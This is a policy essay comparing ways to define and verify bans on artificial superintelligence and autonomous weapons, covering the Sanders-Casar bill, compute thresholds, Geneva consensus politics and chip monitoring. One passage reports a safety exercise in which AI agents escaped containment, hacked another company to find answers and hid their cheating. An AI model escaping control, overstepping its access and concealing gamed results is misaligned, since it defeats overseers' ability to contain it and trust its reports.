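U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It combines an outcome-based definition with a list of warning signs and a compute threshold.

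The outcome part changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, instead used "surpass human intelligence". The bill introduced later that month covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An AI as good as a competent office worker at most things would be superintelligent under the summary but not under the bill. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that nobody could safely test in full.

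The list of traits is meant to make the ban apply before superintelligence exists. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of them. The traits include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

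Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on their list. The magazine also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had earlier, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers a system that merely automates it. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

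Other evidence supports the magazine's reading. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide that they were cheating. The agents showed at least two of the listed traits.

Sanders and Casar might answer that the bill is supposed to affect today's models. They want to pause advanced development anyway, and according to their summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a model by removing the trait. But nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive from a system that writes fluent prose, and a poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans too. The traits are precursors, as the lawyer's essay recommended, but they are not clearly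 defined.

A broader ban also loses supporters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), but the existing bill uses that term only once and never defines it.

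The traits would also affect scientific tools. Casar spoke of medical breakthroughs when presenting the bill. A system that designs proteins for medicine could contribute to one, but it could also help someone design a toxin. Whether the bill would prohibit that system depends on how much help counts as "uplift".

### Training compute

A limit on compute avoids asking what a system can do. Engineers can estimate the operations needed to train a standard language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words or word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on two trillion tokens needs about

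6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That would be slightly too many under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would let people keep using existing models but not train new ones on this scale.

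The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill begins at 10²⁵ operations, ten times higher, so it would not cover either model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. These thresholds serve different purposes, but their hundredfold range shows that a precise number can still rest on a very uncertain judgement about danger.

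The same limit would stop some useful science. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3, a protein model whose largest version took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The model cannot run a company or plan a coup, but it would be just over the limit.

The count also misses much of what happens after the first round of training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes rewarding an existing model for correct answers, which raised its score on a mathematics competition for American school pupils from about 16 per cent to more than 70. This extra training cost roughly a twentieth as much as the original run. Negotiators could include it by counting all the training a model ever receives, but that total would still miss gains from giving a finished model better tools or more time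 to think.

Better algorithms are a larger problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 16 in 32 months, and a run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ today. A company could obey the limit and still build a model more capable than those the limit was supposed to prevent.

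Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, so their agreement would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. Such research is even harder to define. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 and first tested it mainly on translation. A committee looking for research that leads to superintelligence might well have approved it, and a rule broad enough to stop it would also have stopped a great deal of harmless work on translation, speech and biology.

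A compute threshold partly avoids the problem of defining superintelligence. For a year or two, it replaces an argument about intelligence with a number that engineers can calculate and that inspectors can check if they have access to the chips. After that, the rule depends increasingly on what counts as dangerous research, which is about as hard to define.

### Measured performance

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds human ability, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

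Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Perplexity is useful to a regulator because it tends to fall smoothly as models improve, and because it reflects the finished model's ability, including gains from better algorithms that a compute count would not include.

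Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at finishing a software project without making it better at guessing the next word, so a company that had reached the limit would have a strong reason to do more of it.

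Perplexity could be simple to game. Suppose engineers flatten a model's probabilities so that the right token gets one quarter instead of one half but remains the most likely choice. Perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, which makes the model look much weaker, but its answers stay the same if it always picks the most likely token. An inspector with full access could undo this trick, but companies would know their models better than inspectors would.

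Human ability is also an odd reference point for this measure. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even fairly small models of the time. Current models are already superhuman by this standard, so regulators would have to choose a limit with no natural connection to danger. They also couldn't use perplexity on ordinary prose to assess a protein model.

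The table compares the four approaches.

| Definition | Current frontier model | Protein-design model | Model improved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans at essentially all tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only once it has crossed the line |
| Traits in the Act | Covered, on its sponsors' own description | Covered if it gives enough help with weapons | Covered once it shows a trait |
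| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Existing models stay in use, but companies cannot train new ones | Covered if as large as ESM3 | Covered if extra training counts, but not for better tools |
| Perplexity | Depends on the number chosen | Not measurable on ordinary text | Largely missed |

### Which line is harder to draw

Negotiators working on a superintelligence ban have a clear advantage over those discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva because they can limit a measurable quantity, compute, as older treaties limited warheads and missile ranges. Nobody has found a comparable unit for autonomy. A draft agreement with a numerical compute limit could be ready quickly, and its parties would know what they had promised.

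But diplomats in Geneva at least know what existing weapons such as the Harpy do, and can check whether a proposed rule covers them. Negotiators can't test a threshold for superintelligence this way, because nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows which existing model is the last safe one. A good definition of an autonomous weapon should also last, since selecting and attacking a target without human intervention will mean much the same in 2040, whereas a compute threshold becomes less useful every year.

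A combination of definitions would work better than any single one. Governments could use compute to decide which models need scrutiny, test those models for a few specific abilities, and state the outcome they fear as the purpose of the law. This would resemble the two-tier approach, with a broad category for oversight and a narrower one for prohibition. Governments would also face the same dispute over what belongs in the prohibited tier, with much more money at stake.

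On balance, the definition is less of an obstacle to signing a superintelligence ban than it was for autonomous weapons, provided governments accept a crude limit that also stops some harmless work. Keeping the ban effective would be harder than for autonomous weapons, though, because someone must keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limits after the agreement takes effect, and would require only a small number of states, starting with the United States and China, to approve a change. Under a consensus rule like the Convention's, any party with a promising model just below the limit could block the next reduction.

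## The consensus rule and the states that cannot be left out

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, without voting. The chair puts forward a proposal and adopts it if no delegation objects. A UN legal opinion of 2005, which Human Rights Watch quotes, defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single government can therefore block a proposal by objecting, but a government that dislikes a text can also let it pass by staying silent.

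The consensus practice also covers procedure. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) points out that many international bodies settle disputes over the agenda by majority vote, but the Convention does not have that option. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and follows the Geneva talks in more detail than the news agencies do.

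### Why governments accept a veto

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a text that states with large armies reject may change little on the battlefield. Consensus makes supporters look for wording that those states can accept. It also keeps those states attending, because nobody can outvote them on national security. Smaller states lose the advantage of numbers, but each gets a veto, which can be useful to a country with a dangerous neighbour.

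Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, writes that consensus in the Convention "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". In 2021 Switzerland and 15 other states asked governments to invoke it "responsibly and seldom".

The consensus rule is hard to satisfy even when each state is unlikely to object. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. If each had a 2 per cent chance, it would be under 8 per cent. In practice objections are not independent, and negotiators rewrite a text until the likely objectors relent, which weakens it. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter gives the example of the Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons, which restricts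 firebombing in civilian areas but lets armies burn soldiers alive.

### What the expert group deleted in September

The expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to the preparatory committee for the November conference. To reach consensus, delegates had to satisfy the United States and Russia.

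The New Voice of Ukraine, relaying the Washington Post, describes about 15 hours of closed-door talks with the cameras off. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and proposed changes too quickly for smaller teams to follow. They had the group delete requirements that the weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. The group also deleted a clause obliging users to consider ethics and the rule that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

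This account is based on documents and three unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, and neither government commented. If it is accurate, the two governments removed standards that nobody could have enforced against them, since the report had no legal force. They apparently did so because they expected the wording to matter later, in a treaty or in how other states judged their weapons.

The group also agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had referred to "functionally integrated" components. The chair said the new words meant the same but avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer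 Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, Sari argues, a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack. Delegates could agree on the phrase because they did not have to settle what it covers.

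Sari still calls the report a significant breakthrough, since the group had never before agreed on the elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the report for understating the progress states had made, but judges it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Five days in November

The next dispute was over observers' speaking rights, not weapons. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on the Convention's existing protocols, which deal with mines and with explosives left over from war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had insisted that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the chair stop the whole observer segment if any party reported a breach. Its target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used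 its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to them.

Russia did the same at the review conference, blocking the agenda at the opening session on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says delegates got around the block by meeting informally, without the EU and the other observers.

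In the main proposal, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for the parties to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed them early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, NPR reported.

The most important words in the seven states' proposal were "negotiate" and "protocol". A mandate to "negotiate" commits delegates to bargaining over the text of an agreement, and a "protocol" is binding, whereas an "instrument" may not be. Løvold (2026) traced how the wording changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

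| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that codifies existing law and adds rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
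| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Supporters made most of these concessions without getting Russia's agreement. The Russian head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would permit "negotiations". If so, no text that included the word could have passed, however weak the rest of it was. But supporters were afraid of leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters on Friday that having no deal would be "terrible for the world" (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026).

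Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will meet again in 2027 and report back in 2028. It must still work by consensus, so a state that opposes binding rules can object again at the end.

### Who blocked the treaty

Participants and reporters disagree about who was responsible. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". In his headline, Løvold also blames the United States, although in his account of the last night Russia rejects one word after another. A Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out American opposition. Max Tegmark blamed the "consensus principle" itself in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry,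 whose ambassador chaired the conference, blamed no one and welcomed "a significant step forward".

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States. Russia had just shut the EU out of the room, so the diplomats had good reason to blame only Moscow, which makes it more revealing that they named friendly governments. Even inside the EU, France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted only about a dozen opponents of a binding instrument. That count probably leaves out lukewarm governments that never had to state their position.

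Once Russia has objected, such governments can benefit from the veto while staying quiet and keeping their reputations. So nobody can say for certain that the United States would have blocked the protocol alone, though its conduct in September and its five-year proposal make this likely.

### Did the rule cause the failure?

In a narrow sense, the consensus rule made a difference. Reuters reported that some 100 states supported legally binding rules. If all of them were parties to the Convention, they made up about 78 per cent of its members, and a two-thirds vote would have needed only 86 states. Under a two-thirds rule, the seven states would probably have won their mandate by the middle of the week and had no reason to water it down.

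The consensus rule did not stop the parties from banning blinding lasers in 1995. It let a few military powers block a ban on autonomous weapons for everyone, but they opposed the ban because of what they expected to gain from the weapons.

Supporters could also have left the Convention at any time and negotiated among themselves, but they stayed. Carpenter notes that campaigners against land mines and cluster munitions each left after a single disappointing review conference. Governments kept meeting in Geneva for almost five years after the 2021 conference, although Carpenter wrote when it ended that the next meeting on a killer robot treaty would certainly not be there. Supporters stayed partly because no government has offered to host and pay for a separate process, as Canada did for land mines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Many also want a treaty that the military powers will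 join, and consensus at least keeps those powers in the talks.

A treaty can hurt a state that doesn't join it. Allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations using the prohibited weapons, arms companies lose customers, and every civilian killed by such a weapon becomes evidence that the outsider is breaking a norm. The United States and Russia have fought hard against a protocol they could decline to join, which suggests that both governments take these effects seriously. This is a point in favour of negotiating a treaty without them.

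### A treaty made somewhere else

Tegmark urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had asked Norway and others before the conference to prepare a "parallel process". Human Rights Watch has argued for this since 2022 and describes two ways to do it.

One option is a conference of willing states. For land mines and cluster munitions, governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could fully participate in the final negotiations, so opponents could not join just to slow them down. Both conferences also allowed a two-thirds vote on substance, though neither used it. The land mine treaty took about 14 months and the cluster munitions treaty about 15, less time than the expert group now has for working out an instrument.

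The other way is through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can call a negotiating conference. In 2016, 123 states voted to hold one on banning nuclear weapons. The conference adopted a treaty the following year with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the one vote against would have blocked it. But the nuclear-armed states did not take part in the conference, and none has joined the treaty.

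How much such a treaty achieves depends on the weapon and on the members' neighbours. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 99 per cent of the stockpiles they declared, and Human Rights Watch found no report of any member using the weapons. Carpenter argues that these treaties also changed the behaviour of states that never joined. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. The norm against land mines had held for a quarter of a century before 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the land mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

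Autonomous weapons would put similar pressure on those countries, and probably sooner, because their armies can see the weapons being developed in nearby Ukraine. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would mostly bind states that were not going to lead in the technology. It could still be a partial success by shrinking the market for the weapons and making them more shameful to use.

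### Who would have to join a superintelligence ban

Governments do not have to negotiate a superintelligence ban in the Convention or any other body that works by consensus. Two countries could start negotiating one at any time. In this respect, a superintelligence ban faces a smaller obstacle than the autonomous weapons ban faces in Geneva.

A ban that some states don't join may achieve far less than a complete one. A necessary party is a state whose absence would defeat an agreement's purpose. If campaigners are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, any state able to build one is a necessary party.

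A rough calculation shows what different members would contribute. Suppose four states could build a superintelligence within ten years. Without a ban, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of doing so and the other three 30 per cent each, all independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 90 per cent.

If all three followers join a ban and obey it but the leader stays out, the risk is still 70 per cent. If only the leader joins, the risk is about 66 per cent, so the leader's participation reduces it slightly more than that of all three followers combined. An incomplete ban still reduces the risk in this example, and it might also buy time. But if the leader is certain to go ahead, the followers' restraint will not stop a superintelligence from being built.

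The United States and China are clearly necessary parties. American companies build the most capable models and own much of the world's computing power, and Chinese developers are their closest competitors. Britain and France have strong researchers, and the Gulf states have money and are building large data centres, but none of them could currently match the two leaders without imported chips.

Russia probably is not a necessary party to a superintelligence ban for now, because it lacks the chips and the companies. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, Russia did more than any other state to obstruct progress. It could still cause trouble for a superintelligence ban by sheltering a secret project, or by vetoing any attempt by the ban's members to have the UN Security Council punish a violator.

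Other countries matter because they supply AI chips or what is needed to make them. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. South Korean companies produce most of the specialised memory, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. Together, these places can deny chips to a state that refuses to join, but the pressure on that state is much weaker if one of them keeps selling. China makes some AI chips of its own, but fewer and less advanced ones.

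Taiwan is an especially hard case because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty alongside it. The treaty would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories indirectly, perhaps through Taiwanese law and American export rules.

The list of necessary parties would also grow as better algorithms brought a dangerous system within reach of more states.

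### Vetoes by procedure and vetoes by capability

Russia had two kinds of veto in Geneva. It had a procedural veto because the Convention's practice allows any party, including Panama, to stop the agenda. It also had a veto by capability because, unlike Panama, it could make a treaty less valuable by staying out of it and building the weapons.

Moving the negotiations to another forum removes the procedural veto. It also stops governments from using a weapons conference to pursue unrelated grievances, such as Russia's quarrel with the EU. But a state that is able to build the banned technology can still do so if it stays away, or if it signs and later withdraws. Other governments can only persuade such a state that building is against its interests, pay it to stop, punish it for going ahead, or deprive it of what it needs to build.

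A procedural veto is a greater obstacle to banning autonomous weapons than a capable state's refusal to join, because the veto can prevent any treaty at all, while the refusal only limits what a treaty achieves. For superintelligence, refusal is the greater obstacle, because the United States or China could defeat the ban outright by staying out.

Fewer vetoes do not necessarily make agreement easier. If a ban needs only two governments and each has an even chance of accepting it, the chance that both accept is 25 per cent, slightly lower than the 28 per cent chance that none of 128 governments objects when each has a 1 per cent chance of objecting. Two governments can at least bargain directly and make trades in confidence. But each knows that the ban is worthless without it, so each can demand large concessions. China might ask for an end to American restrictions on chip exports, for instance,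 which would weaken the leverage that makes outsiders comply.

Procedure still matters, because the states a treaty cannot leave out have their own rules for approving it. The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always defeat one. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment or an executive agreement, but a successor could abandon either more easily than a treaty that Congress had written into law.

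### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have already agreed on one limit to military AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the much broader blueprint for military AI at the summit in Seoul. Beijing apparently found it easier to accept one narrow commitment, made directly with its main rival, than a long list of principles drafted by many governments.

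The statement is still weak evidence that the two could agree on a ban. It has no legal force and no means of checking compliance, and neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. A ban on superintelligence would require both countries to give up something their companies are spending enormous sums to pursue.

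Competition has since dominated relations over AI. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" by training on their outputs, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). At talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Governments can negotiate despite such disputes, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms treaties while accusing each other of worse. But there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing are discussing a halt.

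The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is designed for this situation. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. The draft assumes that the two countries will not trust each other, so it relies on inspection. A country such as Russia could not hold up the agreement by refusing to join, but the United States and China could each still block it at any stage because of their capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and their design cannot create it.

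A coalition that lacked either the United States or China would be much weaker. If the United States and the chip suppliers agreed on a ban and China refused, they could slow China by withholding chips and equipment. But American leaders would have to stop their own companies while a rival kept working, which would be hard to sustain. If China agreed and the United States refused, China would have far less to withhold.

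### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a broader and gentler approach. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

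These are aims for managing AI, and the announcement does not propose a ban on superintelligence. The compact could still help prepare for one, because governments that report incidents and admit independent inspectors would be building some of what a ban needs and would learn whether their rivals keep even modest promises. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. Des Browne had recommended the opposite order, starting with a ban at home and then building a coalition. Burnham's order avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it makes British action depend on other governments.

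The G20 has one advantage over the Convention, which is that it includes most of the necessary parties and chip suppliers among far fewer governments. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, though not Taiwan. But Russia is also a member, and the G20 too works by consensus. Its declarations are not legally binding.

When the United States boycotted the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could get the Manchester Compact adopted the same way if Russia objected, and lose little. If the United States objected, the others could still adopt the text, but it would not cover most of the companies closest to building superintelligence.

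## Checking that other states comply

Even if every state that mattered signed a ban, each would want evidence that the others were obeying it. Verifying compliance is very difficult for autonomous weapons and, for now, easier for superintelligence.

### The same drone with different software

An inspector can count missiles or measure a warship, but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the same aircraft can attack under remote control or on its own, depending only on whether its software waits for a human command. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that converting a drone from one to the other might be as simple as throwing a software switch.

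Reading the software would not be enough to confirm that a state is complying with a ban. An army could pass the inspection and load a different program into its whole fleet the same night. Scharre and Lamberth point out that this is far quicker than building more missiles or enrichment plants. Few armies would let inspectors read the software anyway, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises a tank could work out how to disguise one.

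### Checking the hardware, the attack or the aftermath

The surest way to make compliance checkable would be to ban something inspectors can see. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because they have no room for a crew and they carry bomb bays, guns or weapon mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, since about 40 countries already own armed drones. For states that fear swarms of small drones hunting people, Scharre and Lamberth describe a narrower ban on all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones. But a ban on small armed drones would miss larger autonomous weapons, and someone could still arm a civilian drone by attaching a grenade. It would also take away the cheap piloted drones that Ukraine depends on.

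Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each attack instead of each weapon. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The drone would record when it fired. Software would compute a short code, called a hash, from each record. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the record from it. Sealed devices with a published design, which Gubrud and Altmann call "glass boxes", would store each hash with the time, and inspectors would collect the hashes regularly. Months later, when a record no longer had military value, inspectors could ask for it and compute its hash again. A match would mean the army had not altered the record since the attack.

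Inspectors would review some attacks chosen at random and others that looked suspicious, for example because a weapon reacted faster than a human could or a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators to control.

The hash cannot show that the original record was honest, and Altmann concedes that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat. An army could fit glass boxes to the drones it declares and keep others in a warehouse. The scheme also relies on the link between station and drone, so jamming would leave gaps even in honest records, and a cheating state could blame every gap on enemy jamming.

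A genuine record may also show that a person authorised an attack without showing how much that person decided. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes a strike that might well have passed such a check. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, most of them children. According to a Military Times investigation, the likely cause was that the Pentagon's targeting software relied on old data listing the school as a military compound. If an officer approved the target, a complete and accurate record would still show human control.

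Without records, investigators have less evidence, because a strike leaves the same crater whether a person or the weapon chose the target. Four years after the reported drone attack in Libya, Altmann still said only that early autonomous models may have been used there.

Gubrud and Altmann also expected other governments to notice a secret programme, because a powerful autonomous weapon would need large-scale trials. This expectation is less reassuring now, because an army can openly test how well its piloted drones recognise vehicles while a person is in control. Those tests can teach it most of what it needs to remove the person later.

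Measuring compute would probably not help much either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limits on compute for military AI, but only hypothesizes that compute is linked to danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Ukraine's drone software, which engineers made by retraining public models, seems to be an example.

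### Why nobody inspects for blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and neither do the bans on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect all three. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind.

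States could probably do without inspectors when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 because a country had so little to gain by cheating. If a country had secretly built a thousand of these lasers, its soldiers could have used them only to blind people they were already able to shoot. The victims' burnt retinas would have revealed the violation, and their army could then have retaliated with the same kind of weapon, which cost about as much as a rifle.

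A state that secretly used autonomous weapons might win battles with them, and the wounds they caused would look like any others. Its enemy could still retaliate, and the overnight software update that makes cheating easy would also make retaliation quick. An army with many piloted drones could make them autonomous soon after its enemy did, provided it had the software ready. This limits what a state can gain by cheating, but it also gives every party to a ban a reason to write the software in advance, even though the ban is meant to disarm them.

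The difficulty of verification has nonetheless done little to block the ban so far. Altmann found it striking that verification was not prominent in the debate, although governments had sometimes used it as a pretext for rejecting earlier treaties. An American commission on AI had called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it. States in Geneva are still arguing about whether to negotiate at all, so they have not had to decide how much cheating they would tolerate.

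### Why AI training is easier to see

Training a leading AI model takes equipment that is hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number of specialised chips at 10,000 or even 100,000. One common type, Nvidia's H100, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly the demand of a large town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

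Inspectors could also start at the factories, because so few companies supply AI chips. Probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them, and their specialised memory makes AI chips easy to tell from phone chips. A state would struggle to copy this supply chain in secret, though China has begun building its own.

A secret data centre can look like any other, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for hidden buildings. New chips are easier to track than those already in use. Millions of AI chips were in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central body that had tracked them.

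### What inspectors could do now

The two documents propose much the same set of checks, some of which governments could begin at once.

| Check | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declarations, sales records and customs data | Chips that can prove where they are |
| Site inspection | Counting chips, installing cameras and seals | Ways to check military sites without exposing secrets |
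| Power monitoring | Finding large data centres | Telling AI training from other heavy computing |
| Workload checks | Operators' declarations, or switching the chips off | Trusted computers for repeating the work, and secure meters on chips |
| Intelligence gathering | Satellites, informers and interviews | Reliable ways to detect research by small teams |

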